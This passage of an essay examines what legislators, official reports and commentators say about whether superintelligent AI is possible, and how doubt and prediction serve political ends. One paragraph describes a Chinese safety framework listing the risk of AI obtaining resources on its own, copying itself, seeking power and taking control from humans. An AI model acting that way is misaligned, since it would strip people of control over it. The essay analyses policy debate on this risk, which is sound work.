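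The question set a limit of ten years and $50 billion. When voters approved the high-speed rail line from San Francisco to Los Angeles in 2008, planners expected it to cost about $33 billion and open by 2020. By 2024, the state's estimate for the same route was between $89 billion and $128 billion. Even if an AI persuaded every official and landowner in California, builders would still have to tunnel through mountains, and they might not be able to finish the line for half the estimated cost.

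Ball may underrate how much persuasion could help overcome the political obstacles. Suppose 40 landowners, councils, agencies and courts can each stop the railway, and each independently agrees to it with a probability of 0.9. The chance that all 40 agree is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. If a very persuasive AI raised each probability to 0.99, that chance would rise to about 67 per cent. A modest gain in persuasiveness could therefore greatly improve the chances of a project that many people can block. But opponents could also use a persuasive AI, and they would need to win over only one of the 40.

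In a debate in late 2025, Ball also objected that superintelligence was too vague a concept to write into legislation. His opponent, the physicist Max Tegmark, wants a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The order of September 2026 gives Ball's objection some support, because its definition of super intelligence is broad enough to include a spam filter. A vague definition makes a ban harder to draft, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible.

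### Legislators and official reports

The Obama administration's 2016 report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* agreed with what it described as the consensus among industry experts, that AI with general human abilities was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". This was a judgement about timing, since it would make little sense to call a concern long-term if superintelligence could never exist.

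In the US Senate in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Sam Altman's 2015 warning that superhuman machines threatened humanity's existence. He then told Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Blumenthal seems to have replaced an unfamiliar idea with a familiar one, which fits Mowshowitz's assertion that most people in policy take only present-day AI seriously. He didn't deny that machines could far surpass people.

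Two years later, in September 2025, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme. The bill covers "artificial superintelligence" and, unlike Trump's order, defines the term partly by ability. Anyone who had judged Blumenthal's beliefs by his 2023 remark would have been wrong about what he was prepared to take seriously in 2025.

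In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. It described AGI as AI that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This is a higher level of capability than the senators' definition of superintelligence requires.

| Source | Term | What a machine must do to qualify |
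|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Super intelligence | Make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Artificial superintelligence | Match or exceed people at most tasks, act independently for long periods and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control |
| The commission | Artificial general intelligence | Match or exceed people in every area of thought and surpass the sharpest minds at every task |
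| Bostrom | Superintelligence | Be much more capable than the best humans in practically every field |

Someone who believes that AI cannot be much more capable than humans could accept that machines will meet the first definition, and perhaps the second, which a machine can satisfy by matching people. They could accept that machines will meet the commission's definition only if those machines surpass the sharpest minds by just a little. The commission's recommendation therefore comes close to rejecting their view. But the commission wanted the United States to develop the technology before China, and it gave few reasons for thinking the technology was possible.

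Representative Jill Tokuda also raised the subject at a House hearing on competition with China in June 2025. She asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent superintelligent actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Her question doesn't state a belief, but it shows that she considered the possibility serious enough to raise with witnesses.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in October 2023 that in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could completely lose control of the kind of AI sometimes called superintelligence. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the British Parliament had backed a campaign whose statement says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. Their support suggests that they think such systems are possible, although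 some may have cared more about the statement's call for binding regulation.

Britain's Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, took a more cautious approach, setting out five scenarios for AI in 2030 around the time of Sunak's speech. In one, highly capable systems act with surprising independence. In another, called "AI Disappoints", progress is slower than people had hoped. That scenario covers only this decade, so it isn't a prediction that AI will stop improving for good. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Yoshua Bengio led with advisers nominated by 30 countries, also treats the pace of future progress as uncertain, with possibilities from slow to extremely rapid.

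In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected this to happen in 2026. She did not say whether AI would go beyond human reasoning. A group of scientists later asked her to withdraw the remark, which they said came from AI companies' marketing. Officials often get their forecasts from these companies, so an official who repeats a chief executive's prediction adds little independent evidence.

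In September 2024, a Chinese national standards committee on cybersecurity published an AI safety framework. It lists the risk that AI might one day obtain resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The committee doesn't estimate how likely this is. Like Vance's answer, this fear of losing control is only indirect evidence of how capable the committee thinks AI could become, but it is hard to reconcile with confidence that AI will remain a tool.

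These officials and advisers are a handful of the many thousands who deal with AI, and people with unusual views on superintelligence are more likely to talk about it. Their statements show that concern about superintelligence has reached several governments, but not how common that concern is or how many quieter colleagues believe that AI cannot be much more capable than humans.

### Doubt and prediction as political tools

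Officials may make some of these statements for political advantage rather than out of belief. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, examined how skeptical claims could be used this way in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). He compared the debate with earlier ones over tobacco, industrial chemicals and global warming. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades making the link between smoking and cancer look uncertain, because governments are slow to regulate while experts seem to disagree.

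Baum argued that AI companies could do the same if concern about superintelligence threatened their profits. He expected the tactic to work well, since the subject is inherently uncertain and companies could quote or fund the many sincere sceptics. But he judged that most scepticism at the time was honest intellectual debate.

Sacks argued for less regulation by citing competition and the state of current models, rather than by claiming that AI cannot be much more capable than the best humans. That claim would have strongly supported his case, because governments would have no need to regulate superintelligence if it were impossible.

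James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the opposite charge in *The Politics of Superintelligence*, an essay published in *Noema* in December 2025. He argues that predictions of superintelligence serve the people who make them. If people believe a godlike machine is inevitable, the companies building it seem to be the only ones who can manage it, and their commercial decisions seem unavoidable. He says the predictions also draw public attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as surveillance and the exploitation of low-paid workers.

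Trump's speech to the UN fits this description quite well, since he used the prospect of winning "super intelligence" as a reason to encourage the industry. The proposals for testing or banning superintelligence fit it less well, because they would put governments in charge of decisions that companies now make. Altman and Brockman's plan for shared limits is harder to classify, because it would restrain their company but also let the leading laboratories help write the rules.

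The American administration opposed heavy regulation in both 2025 and 2026, but its spokesmen moved from playing the technology down to playing it up. In 2025 Sacks argued that heavy regulation was unnecessary because the doomers were wrong. In 2026 Trump argued that it was dangerous because super intelligence would decide who wins. Since both arguments supported the same policy, it is hard to infer the administration's beliefs from its language or its interests.

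Supporters' motives also don't show which side is right. Both sides have supporters who would gain from persuading others, so if having something to gain made a claim false, both claims would be false. But one of them must be true, because either some machine could be much more capable than the best humans or none could.

A motive also doesn't prove that a speaker is lying. People who benefit from a belief often come to hold it sincerely, and an official who has spent years promoting an industry may be convinced by its forecasts. Private documents are better evidence of sincerity. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "Doubt is our product", which revealed a good deal about the company's intentions. But the evidence that cigarettes cause cancer came from doctors, who had compared the health of thousands of smokers and non-smokers years earlier.
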